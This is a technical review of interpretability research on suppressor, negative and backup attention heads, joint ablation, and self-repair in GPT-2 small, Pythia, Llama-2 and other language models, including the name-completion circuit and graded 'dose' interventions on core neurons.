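In an earlier paper, Ortu and colleagues studied prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". They found that some heads, including L10H7, favoured the true answer, and called them factual recall heads. This suggests that the heads detect and suppress false statements. But if they only suppress copying, they should suppress true statements just as readily. The distinction matters for attempts to stop a model from repeating falsehoods.

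In a reproducibility study, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these two explanations in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts for each. They confirmed that multiplying the attention from L10H7 and L11H10 to the false word made GPT-2 give the true answer more often. A factor of 10 worked best, and beyond that the model increasingly produced other words. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads did not reproduce the trend. When the prompt stated the truth, strengthening the heads could suppress the correct word as well. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general, which fits the weight tests, where L10H7 suppressed nearly the whole vocabulary. They also note that the strength of the effect varied with the subject matter, and more so in the larger model.

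Suppose the behaviour score is the false answer's logit minus the true answer's. L10H7 lowers the logit of whichever answer appears in the prompt, so it is a suppressor when the prompt contains the falsehood and a driver when it contains the truth. Its average effect over an even mix of these prompts could be close to zero, and an engineer might delete it on the assumption that this would do no harm. The model would then repeat more of whatever its prompt contains, including falsehoods.

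### How suppression develops in training

Dahiya and Blondin (*Copying Before Suppression*, 2026) traced suppressing heads back through the training of three Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used the name-completion task, in which "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Their score was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. They replaced each head in the fully trained models in turn with its average output and selected the head whose replacement lowered the score most.

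In the 160M model, the selected head was L8H9. Replacing it cut the score from 3.790 to 1.131, which lowered the odds for the correct name from about 44 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The model still preferred the correct name on 78 per cent of prompts. Replacing the selected heads in the two larger models lowered the score by 1.76 and 1.59. Dahiya and Blondin chose the head with the largest effect in each model, so these figures are weak evidence about a typical suppressor. L8H9 suppresses the wrong name, which helps the model with the task, whereas L10H7 suppresses the correct one.

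Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name for a period. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160M model chose the correct name on 32 per cent of prompts, although its loss on general text was still improving. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, and replacing the outputs of a selected group of them with their averages raised the score by 0.804. L8H9 was almost inactive, with less than 1 per cent of its attention on the repeated name's second mention. A thousand steps later that share was 85 per cent, and the model was recovering.

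Dahiya and Blondin then copied L8H9's final weights into the model at step 2,000 and changed nothing else. The score rose from −0.753 to 0.849, which closed 35 per cent of the gap to the trained model. In the two larger models, the same operation closed 68 and 41 per cent. Copying in eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11 per cent. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left the model below chance, so training still had to change what the head computed, not just the strength of its output.

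These results show that the drivers of an error operate before their suppressor exists, and that adding a single suppressor can reverse the model's preference. They don't show that L8H9 stops suppressing when the copying heads are ablated, as L10H7 does without the Name Mover Heads. Replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name lowered L8H9's attention to the second mention from 0.93 to 0.68. The head may therefore be responding partly to the repetition itself, in which case it could keep suppressing the name even after the copying heads are ablated.

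Dahiya and Blondin found the strongest suppressor head at L10H10 in one copy of GPT-2 small and at L10H7 in another, separately trained copy. A list of heads to exempt from ablation therefore isn't safe to reuse on a different training run, even when the architecture is the same.

### Suppression in larger models

A single dominant suppressor may be a feature of small models. In *Copy Suppression*, the peer-reviewed version of the same study, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found copy-suppressing heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but these heads had much smaller direct effects than those in GPT-2 small. On the name-completion task, the Llama-2 heads did not divide into ones that raise the right name and ones that lower it. They suggest that models with more heads spread the work across more of them.

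In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already found suppression spread out in this way in Llama-2. They told the 7-billion-parameter chat model to answer truthfully but never to use a certain word. When that word was the right answer, the odds of the model giving it were on average more than 1,000 times lower than when the forbidden word was irrelevant. They split the final vector into 1,057 terms, one for the starting vector and one for each of the 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, and moved terms from runs where the right answer was forbidden into runs where it was allowed. Moving the top 35 terms, which came from 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, produced as much suppression as moving all 1,057. The same test took 36 terms in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

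The heads in this group had no common design. The top ten gave the forbidden word 20 per cent of their attention on average, compared with less than 1 per cent for the rest. The strongest, L18H9, gave it 57 per cent, while L31H27, which ranked in the top dozen, gave it 0.04 per cent. Some heads outside the group looked more like suppressors than some inside it. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determines where even one of these heads attends, but they found that the heads attend more to the forbidden word when the model would otherwise answer with it. This resembles L10H7's dependence on earlier predictions.

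Some of these heads also suppress words that are not forbidden. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model named California as the state of the Golden Gate Bridge with a probability of 96.3 per cent. Describing the assistant as "from California" in the instructions cut this to 17.7 per cent, because suppressors attended to "California". Restoring the top suppressor's output from the ordinary run raised the probability only to 37.3 per cent, so other components were also suppressing the word.

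### How common opposing writes are

*Through the Looking Glass* measures this more broadly, across 18 models. It divides each model into units smaller than a head or an MLP layer (single neurons and single channels of a head's output) and adds up everything they contribute for and against the predicted token. In the abstract, the opposing contributions are a median of seven times "the mass carrying it", which, as the main text makes clear, means the net contribution after the two sides have cancelled. If the net is 1 and the opposition is 7, the support is 8, so the opposing contributions are about seven eighths as large as the supporting ones.

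Few of these writes seem to come from dedicated suppressors. The study compared pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions, and found no components that specifically suppress the losing token. That token still received net support in at least 95 per cent of pairs, and the opposition to it was no different from that to any other token. L10H7 differs because it suppresses words that already appear in the text and that the model is about to repeat.

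Even this unspecific opposition makes ranking units by the absolute size of their contributions a poor way to choose which to delete. In the paper's main model, deleting the 64 units with the most positive contributions lowered the target's logit by 5.5 times the average change in other logits. Deleting the 64 with the largest absolute contributions gave a ratio of only 3.2.

### When one suppressor feeds another

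L11H10, one layer after L10H7, also suppresses copying, but it does less when L10H7 has already lowered a prediction. If L10H7 alone is ablated, L11H10 suppresses more, so the ablation understates how much suppression L10H7 provides.

McDougall and colleagues found part of this link in the model's loss on ordinary text. Removing L10H7's direct write to the output raised the loss by 0.0102. Keeping that write but removing it from the input to all later components raised the loss by 0.0016. About half of that increase came from L11H10, which suppressed tokens that L10H7 had already suppressed. But the KL divergence hardly changed, so the evidence for this indirect route is weaker than for the head's direct effect.

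As an invented example of how this arrangement could affect a joint ablation, suppose two drivers add 3 and 2 in favour of a repeated word, a suppressor cancels half of what it reads, and a later suppressor cancels half of what is left.

| Ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.25 |
| the larger driver | 0.5 |
| either suppressor | 2.5 |
| both suppressors | 5 |
| the larger driver and one suppressor | 1 |
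| the larger driver and both suppressors | 2 |

Each suppressor has an effect of −1.25 on its own, but the two together have an effect of −3.75, so their interaction is −1.25. Deleting the larger driver and one suppressor leaves the score below its starting point, but deleting the other suppressor as well raises the score above it.

The outcome depends on how much each suppressor cancels and how that changes when the other is gone. Dissecting the heads one at a time doesn't reveal either. The weight tests on L10H7 give it one idealised token at a time, and the ablation behind the 76.9 per cent figure restricts only that head's direct effect. Wang and colleagues moved terms into the final sum without letting later components respond, so they did not test what the model does when it runs without those 35 components. GPT-2 small also has backup heads that start to copy the right name once the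 Name Mover Heads are gone, and no one would expect them from L10H7's weights.

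## Group knockouts in the name-copying circuit of GPT-2 small

Researchers discovered the backup heads when they ablated the Name Mover Heads together and GPT-2 small still did its task almost as well as before. Several teams have since ablated other combinations of heads in the same circuit, and these experiments are among the best-measured examples of joint ablation in a language model.

### The task and its heads

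The circuit performs the name-completion task from the earlier sections, which researchers call indirect object identification. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the behaviour score is again the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* used 15 such templates, filled with names from a list of 100. Across 100,000 prompts, the average score was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

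"Mary" is the correct answer, so nobody would want to remove this behaviour. The measurements are still relevant to unwanted behaviours, because the arithmetic of joint ablation depends only on the signs and sizes of the effects.

*Interpretability in the Wild* traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Four groups matter most for joint ablation:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
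| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Supposed to take over when the Name Mover Heads are gone |

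The other nine heads detect that "John" is repeated and pass on its position. The four S-inhibition heads use this information to control which name the model copies. When the researchers replaced these four heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which the two names had swapped roles, the Name Mover Heads copied "John" instead, and the average score fell from 3.55 to −3.16.

### What the first knockouts found

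The original study traced the circuit backwards from the output. It ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one head's output with the output that head produces on a prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". All the other heads were held fixed, so the change in the score came from that head's direct effect. Replacing the output of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the score sharply, while replacing that of L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. The study called the first three the Name Mover Heads and the other two the negative heads.

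Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies. To check that they hadn't missed any, the researchers mean-ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, with three-name prompts as the reference set. The score fell by only 5 per cent, or about 0.2. When they repeated the direct-effect test on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. *Interpretability in the Wild* named eight of these the Backup Name Mover Heads. The negative heads also opposed the right answer less than before, and L10H7 now supported it.

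The researchers suggested that dropout might be responsible, but did not test this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which rewards a model for working with parts missing.

The researchers also looked for less obvious interactions by deleting the same heads from the full model and from a version in which only the circuit was working. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the two scores should have stayed close. They did for random sets and for whole groups such as the Name Mover Heads. But when the researchers built sets step by step to make the scores differ as much as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the intact score. These sets usually mixed heads from different groups in ways the researchers could not interpret. Knockouts of whole functional groups can therefore miss some of the largest interactions.

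### Twenty-six heads against 144

Vaidyanathan and colleagues re-examined the circuit using 1,000 prompt pairs, each consisting of an original prompt and a matched three-name prompt. They used resample ablation at every position. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the score by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all 144 heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the pairs, so a few odd prompts can't account for the result.

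The figure for all 144 heads follows largely from the design of the experiment. When every head's output comes from the three-name prompt, the final position keeps only the last word of the original prompt, which is the same in both prompts. The model must then respond as it would to the three-name prompt, which contains nothing to favour "Mary" over "John". The average score should therefore be close to zero, which implies an intact score of about 3.7, near the 3.56 in the original study. The last column of the table uses the 3.7 estimate.

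| Heads ablated | Fall in score | Approximate score left |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3.7 |
| the 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 | 2.2 |
| the 26 in the circuit | 4.75 | −1.1 |
| all 144 | 3.68 | 0 |

Without the circuit heads, the model prefers "John", and deleting the other 118 heads as well removes that preference. Together, those 118 heads have an effect of +1.44 when the circuit is intact and −1.08 when it is deleted, so the decomposition formula gives an interaction of −2.52 between the two sets. This sign inversion, from driver to suppressor, makes the larger ablation less effective than the smaller one.

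It is unclear why the outside heads start to favour "John". The name appears twice in the prompt, so heads that copy names indiscriminately might favour it when nothing steers them away, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test this.

This is non-monotone ablation rather than backfire, because the score never rises above its unedited level. Stopping after the 26 heads gives the lowest score. Deleting all 144 brings the model closer to treating the two names equally, but it also prevents the model from using anything in its prompt before the last word.

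The 26 heads are also a real example of suppressor contamination. Five of them have negative effects when ablated alone: the two negative heads, two of the backup heads and, surprisingly, the Name Mover Head L9H6. The separate effects of all 26 add up to 5.66, and the joint effect is about 0.9 lower because of interactions between the heads.

### A name mover that acts as a suppressor

L9H6 is one of the three heads that write "Mary" most strongly to the output, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated it alone, the score rose by 0.47. Only the model's two negative heads had a more negative effect. L9H6's direct and total effects therefore have opposite signs, as in the earlier example of a later component that cancels more than it receives.

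The other two Name Mover Heads are drivers, but their effects are only 0.29 (L9H9) and 0.38. L9H9 is the head described earlier whose large contribution almost disappears under ordinary ablation. Later heads probably compensate when any one of the three Name Mover Heads is missing, partly because the negative heads have less to suppress. The study doesn't break down the response to ablating L9H6, so the reason it overshoots is unknown.

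A separate experiment supports the finding that L9H6 can hurt the model's performance. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the circuit and calculated how much each head reduced the model's prediction error when added to each combination of the others. L9H6's lowest value was negative, so the model predicted better without it in at least one combination. The single-head ablation shows that the intact model is one such case, which this result alone does not show.

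### How effects change when other heads are gone

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the effects of single heads after ablating the three Name Mover Heads together. The table gives the effects of L10H7 and the eight backup heads before and after this ablation. Some of the later values are the original effect plus the reported interaction.

| Head | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the Name Mover Heads |
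|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative) | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L10H6 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| L11H9 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| L9H7 | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| L10H1 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| L10H10 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

L10H7 and L11H2 change from suppressors to drivers. Copy suppression explains why L10H7 stops suppressing "Mary", but that alone would only bring its effect to zero. To become a driver, the head must either lower "John" more than "Mary" or help through its influence on later heads, and the measurements don't distinguish between these.

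This reversal helps the engineer. Deleting L10H7 from the intact model raises the score by 1.25, but deleting it after the Name Mover Heads lowers the score by a further 0.27. An engineer who tested heads one at a time and left L10H7 alone would therefore miss only that small reduction. The outside heads pose a greater risk because they change from raising the score to lowering it, so deleting them becomes harmful even though it looked safe.

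The negative heads also depend on the S-inhibition heads. Ablating L8H6 shrinks the effect of L10H7 from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of L11H10 from −0.83 to −0.41, probably because the Name Mover Heads then copy "Mary" less strongly, which leaves less for the negative heads to suppress. Ablating any one of the other three S-inhibition heads also weakens both negative heads, but by less.

L8H6 is the strongest driver in the model, with an effect of 1.21. Ablating it together with L10H7 lowers the score by about 0.6, only half as much as ablating L8H6 alone. The separate effects of the two heads add up to almost exactly zero, so the drop comes almost entirely from their interaction of +0.63. The pair is non-monotone because L10H7 is a suppressor, and the interaction only partly offsets the effect of removing it.

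Pairwise tests can also miss an inversion. The interaction between L11H2 and L9H9, the strongest writer among the Name Mover Heads, is only 0.01, but it is 0.60 with all three Name Mover Heads ablated. Someone who tested L11H2 only against L9H9 would conclude that the two heads do not interact.

### What counts as a backup head

*Interpretability in the Wild* found that four of the eight backup heads, L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10, closely resemble Name Mover Heads in what they attend to and write. Of these four, only L10H6 becomes noticeably more important when the Name Mover Heads are removed. The other three have interactions with the Name Mover group of 0.02 or less in magnitude, so each contributes about the same whether or not the group is working. These three don't fit the usual account, in which backup heads are spare copies of the Name Mover Heads that stay mostly idle until they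 are needed, because their effects should then grow when the Name Mover Heads are gone.

These heads made the list partly because of how the researchers chose it. The researchers ranked heads by direct effect after the knockout and kept the eight that passed a 2 per cent threshold and were outside other groups. They did not require the effect to have grown, so a head that had contributed steadily all along could qualify.

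L9H0's output can't change when L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 is ablated, because the first two are in the same layer as L9H0 and the third is in a later one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* left L9H0 and L9H7 out of a test on this circuit because changes to L9H6 and L9H9 could not reach them.

L10H1 and L10H10 can read what the layer 9 heads write, so their output could change when those heads are removed. They may always be active alongside the Name Mover Heads. Or they may write more when the Name Mover Heads are gone, but because the interaction measures total effects, changes in later components could cancel the gain. Gong and colleagues found that the direct effect of L10H6 did grow, from 0.07 to 0.21, after they removed the Name Mover Heads.

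The three heads that change most don't look like spare name movers. L11H2 (a change of 0.60) attends mainly to the first "John" and writes towards "John", L10H2 (0.26) attends equally to both names, and L10H7 (1.52) suppresses whatever it copies. By comparison, L10H6 changes by 0.10. Much of what looks like backup may therefore be opposition that weakens or reverses. This fits the share of self-repair that McDougall and colleagues traced to the two negative heads.

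This matters when an engineer wants to delete the backups along with the main drivers. Choosing heads that resemble the Name Mover Heads would select three whose effects barely change and miss those that respond most. Deleting L10H1 and L10H10 would still help, since both remain drivers, but it wouldn't prevent most of the recovery.

### Predicting which ablation will work

In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) tested whether allowing for interactions between heads helps predict the effects of joint ablations. Erramilli measured the average effect of ablating 160 combinations of the 13 Name Mover, negative and backup heads, fitted several simple models to the results, and used them to predict the effects of 320 new combinations of four to ten heads.

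A model that added up a fixed effect for each head was off by 0.486 on average. A model that counted the heads in each group and let the groups interact reduced the error to 0.395. Letting only the Name Mover and negative groups interact gave an error of 0.394, although Erramilli cautions that other explanations are possible.

Including group interactions improved the predictions but not the choice of ablations. Erramilli used the models to pick ablations that should lower the score by a set amount, then measured how far the change on each prompt was from that target. The average miss was 1.016 with plain addition and 1.015 with all the group interactions. The interaction model picked sets whose average effects were closer to the target but varied more from prompt to prompt. An ablation that lowers the score by 1 on average can still backfire on particular prompts, for example by lowering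 the score by 3 on half of them and raising it by 1 on the rest.

### One small model and one template task

Other models do the same task with different circuits. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six chose the right name at least 98.9 per cent of the time. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that makes the model give another prompt's answer when their outputs are replaced with outputs from that prompt. The set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models, though some of the five needed three under a stricter threshold.

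A negative head can have the opposite effect on the answer in a larger model. The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found a negative head in GPT-2 medium that lowers the logit of "John" instead, which helps the model answer correctly. The label "negative" is therefore not enough to predict whether deleting a head will raise or lower a given behaviour score.

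The prompts are also narrow. When *Interpretability in the Wild* added a natural sentence that mentioned "Mary" a second time, the average score fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" on 23 per cent of prompts. The heads' signs could well differ on such prompts.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions between components on another GPT-2 small task, but reported no change of sign. The model had to complete phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.37 and ablating another lowered it by 0.52. Ablating both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89, because each layer partly made up for the loss of the other.

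The results also depend on what replaces the ablated outputs. In the original study, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the score by 0.46. In the newer study, resample-ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. The two experiments also left the circuit heads intact at different positions, so the replacement method may not explain the whole gap.

The choice of replacement prompt matters even more. A prompt that swaps "Mary" and "John" instead of introducing three new names still contains a repeated name, so ablation no longer reveals the heads that detect repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L5H5 has the second-largest effect with three-name prompts but drops out of the top 26 with swapped prompts. The 26-against-144 result would probably disappear too. Replacing all 144 heads' outputs with those from the swapped prompt would make the model prefer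 "John" as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", giving a score of about −3.7, and ablating the 26 circuit heads is unlikely to push the score lower.

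## Graded interventions and the question of self-repair

The experiments on GPT-2 small show that a head's effect can shrink, grow or change sign once other heads are gone, but they don't show why. Later components might take over the deleted heads' function, as the name "backup head" suggests. Or they might already have been opposing those heads and now have less to oppose. The difference matters in practice because an engineer can measure opposition in the intact model, but has to delete something to find components that take over only after a deletion.

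### From backup heads to noisy repair

The idea that other components take over from an ablated one began with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues called a similar pattern in Chinchilla the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows lost heads. But in both models, part of the repair came from components that suppressed the prediction less after the ablation.

These studies used narrow tasks or ablated whole layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* tested single heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, for example, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured self-repair over a million tokens of the model's training data. Self-repair is the part of the lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the correct token's logit.

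Many late heads showed self-repair on average, in models of several sizes and families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how far the logit would fall when the head was ablated. On some tokens the repair was larger than the effect it replaced, so the ablation backfired and the model predicted the right token more strongly. Averaged over all the text, ablating a repaired head still lowered the logit.

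Some of the repair came from neurons in the last MLP layer that lowered the correct token's logit, but lowered it less after the ablation, which the researchers call anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, they ablated one late head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On over 40 per cent of those tokens, a single neuron restored at least a tenth of the lost direct effect. The neurons differed between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens, so deleting a short list of neurons would not prevent most of the repair.

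The researchers concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They also discussed a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which each layer improves on a draft of the prediction. If an early head doesn't make its usual contribution, the information that triggers that contribution stays in the residual stream and activates a later head with the same ability. The later head would then really be taking over the work, although no head would need to be a dedicated spare. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads did start copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read.

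### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair involves no later head or neuron at all. Every contribution to the logits is divided by σ, the size of the final vector, so if an ablation makes this vector smaller, all the remaining contributions grow. Let g be the old σ divided by the new one. If a head is zeroed and no later component reacts, then

new score = g × (old score − direct effect of the head)

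With a score of 5, a direct effect of 0.2 and g = 1.1, the new score is 1.1 × 4.8 = 5.28. The ablation raises the score even though the head supports the behaviour directly and no other component has changed its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports cases like this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could change in response. Zeroing the head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when its direct effect was positive.

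Rescaling multiplies a logit difference by a positive number, so it can strengthen or weaken the model's preference between two tokens but can't reverse it. How often it strengthens the preference depends partly on the type of ablation. For another last-layer head, on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest, zero ablation shrank the final vector every time, mean ablation 98.75 per cent of the time, and resample ablation 90.66 per cent of the time.

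Rescaling restored about 30 per cent of the ablated head's direct effect, averaged over heads in many layers of several models. The figure is rough because the researchers limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent to keep extreme ratios from dominating the average. Elsewhere they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and self-repair restores 0.6 of it, a contribution of 0.3 from rescaling is 30 per cent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

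### Ablation as a dose

A single deletion can't show whether a later component switches on when a signal disappears or responds in proportion to the signal's strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore varied the strength of the intervention. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged short factual statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The behaviour score was the average logit of the tokens for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong one. The tests used between 478 and 598 pairs per model, all of which the model judged correctly.

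The study worked with units smaller than a head or an MLP layer, mostly single neurons. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for more than half of the verdict. Replacing their values with the ones they take on the partner statement lowered the score by 53 to 57 per cent.

Suppose a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. A dose of λ sets the neuron to

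m + λ × (a − a′)/2

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its ordinary value. At 0 it has the same value for both statements, so it no longer separates true from false. At −1 it has the value it ordinarily takes for the other statement, which inverts the signal. Doses between +1 and −1 therefore keep the neuron between two values it takes naturally. The researchers also tested doses as low as −7, far outside this range.

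To see how a later unit responds, they nested a second intervention inside the first:

1. Set the core to dose λ and record the score.
2. With the core still at that dose, replace the later unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core dosed there too.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.

The result, E(λ), is the later unit's effect once the core has been partly ablated or inverted. The unit supports the correct verdict at that dose if E(λ) is positive and opposes it if E(λ) is negative.

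### The affine law

Between +1 and −1, E(λ) was close to a straight line for most units:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant, own, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope, γ, is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. The paper calls a unit with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay.

These labels describe how a unit responds to the core, not its sign in the intact model. One Mistral counterweight had an own value of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so its fitted effect in the intact model was 0.302 − 0.083 = +0.219, which made it a driver.

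The law predicts that taking the core from +1 to 0 changes the unit's effect from own + γ to own, so the interaction between them is −γ. This interaction is positive for a counterweight, so ablating the counterweight and the core together removes more of the behaviour than the sum of their separate effects. It is negative for a relay, so the joint ablation removes less than that sum. A relay changes from driver to suppressor if own is negative but own + γ is positive. A counterweight changes from suppressor to driver if own is positive but own + γ is negative.

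The researchers chose the units from the weights alone, looking for ones that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". Of the 81 units that came after a core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Counterweights may not outnumber relays among units chosen in another way.

Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a held-out R² ranging from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. Because these doses lie between the fitted ones, this is stronger evidence that the response is gradual than that it is exactly linear, and a slightly curved line fitted better. Beyond −1, most responses levelled off.

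The counterweights that the researchers examined most closely also responded in the models' pretrained versions, so instruction tuning did not create the pattern. This is good evidence that many later units oppose the core before anyone ablates it, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that self-repair has one explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't rule out a real takeover, in which a unit does not respond to the core in the intact model and starts working only after a deletion. Their main evidence also comes from a single true/false task, measured at one answer token, so it doesn't show how later units behave over a long answer.

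### Which contributions change sign

For each model, the paper features one counterweight whose contribution crosses zero. The table gives the sum of each counterweight's average effects on true and false statements. The label L38.n7088 means neuron 7088 in layer 38.

| Unit | Intact model (+1) | Core inverted (−1) | Extreme dose (−7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L23.n8972 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
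| Gemma L38.n7088 | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen L27.n13033 | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
| Mistral L31.n8773 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

A large part of Gemma's rise from −2.1 to +3.9 therefore occurs only at unnatural doses. Qwen's neuron doesn't support the verdict anywhere in the natural range. Across all reliable units, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found 21 crossings inside that range and 32 beyond it.

Even the crossings between 0 and −1 involve more than deletion. Setting the core to the same value on every statement removes its information about the verdict but can't invert it, so under the law each later unit ends up at its own value. All four units in the table have negative own values, so deleting the core would weaken their opposition without turning it into support. In these models, deletion weakens opposition much more often than it inverts the sign. By the fitted lines, only nine of the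 68 units change sign by dose 0, and all nine have slopes of 0.015 or less in magnitude.

If the core is inverted instead, the effect of also removing the counterweight depends on the model. In Gemma, with the core at −1, the score on true statements was 1.55, and replacing L38.n7088's activation with its partner value lowered it to 1.08. In Qwen, doing the same to L27.n13033 raised the score from 1.12 to 1.50. This undid part of the inversion's effect, but it was not a backfire, because the score was still far below the intact model's score of nearly 6.7. In all four models, the overall score fell with each step from +1 through −1 to −7, despite the counterweights.

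### Dosing two cores at once

Gemma, Qwen and Mistral each have two core neurons. In Mistral, dosing both at −1 or −3 changed the opposing units by more than the sum of the changes from dosing each alone, whereas the effects would add if the two neurons acted independently. The paper's explanation is that when only one core neuron is dosed, the other still carries part of the signal.

The paper presents this as a general result at low doses, but its figures for Gemma don't fit. At −1, dosing both cores changed the opposing units by 0.43 on average, slightly less than the 0.47 obtained by adding the cores' separate effects (0.34 and 0.13). The number of sign changes still depended heavily on dosing both. At −3, which is outside the natural range, 10 of the 12 opposing units crossed zero with both cores dosed, but only 3 did with either core alone. Testing one core at a time would have missed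 most of these changes.

### The same test in GPT-2 small

The researchers repeated the experiment on the name-completion task. They used two Name Mover Heads, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core and swapped the two names in each prompt to make its partner. Seven of the ten heads they tested in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by L11H2 at −0.13 and L10H2 at −0.08. These are the same three heads whose effects changed most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads. Two backup heads, L10H1 and L10H6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The two studies used different prompts and interventions, so their agreement strengthens the case that much of the apparent backup in this circuit is reduced opposition. The count of seven heads is less certain, because leaving the intact dose out of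 the fits removed two of them and added one that the intervention couldn't reach.

As the dose varied, the contribution of L11H10, the other negative head, first fell and then rose. Much of the core's influence on L11H10 passes through L10H7, which was also changing. When the researchers added L10H7 to the core and dosed all three heads together, L11H10's response became nearly linear and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. Changes in L10H7 had hidden most of L11H10's dependence on the Name Mover Heads.

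### Predicting the slopes from the weights

A unit can respond to the core directly only if it reads what the core writes. For each later unit, the researchers measured how closely the core's output vector aligned with the weights the unit uses to read the residual stream. They compared this alignment with that of 2,000 units drawn at random from the same layer. Units with higher alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma.

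The alignment score has no sign, so it can't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also tracks the size of a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope. It misses any influence that works by changing where a head attends. In GPT-2 small, where the researchers could test this separately, the slopes correlated with alignment to the query weights, which help determine where a head attends, but not with alignment to the key or value weights.

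An engineer could use the score to decide which units to measure first, but would still have to intervene to find out which to delete. A unit's position in the model matters too. One Qwen neuron had an alignment score of 14, among the highest in the study, but it sat in the same layer as the first core neuron, too early to receive input from either core neuron.

### Why two estimates of rescaling differ

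*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5 per cent of the counterweights' response, far below the earlier figure of 30 per cent. The two figures measure different things, so both could be right.

The 30 per cent is a change in the correct token's whole logit. Suppose the logit is 15, ablation removes 1, and the rescaling factor g is 1.02. The logit ends at 1.02 × 14 = 14.28 instead of 14, which restores 28 per cent of what the ablation removed. The 4.5 per cent is a change in one unit's contribution. If that contribution is −1, the same factor changes it by only 0.02. Rescaling also can't explain why a unit's contribution changes sign, because g is always positive.

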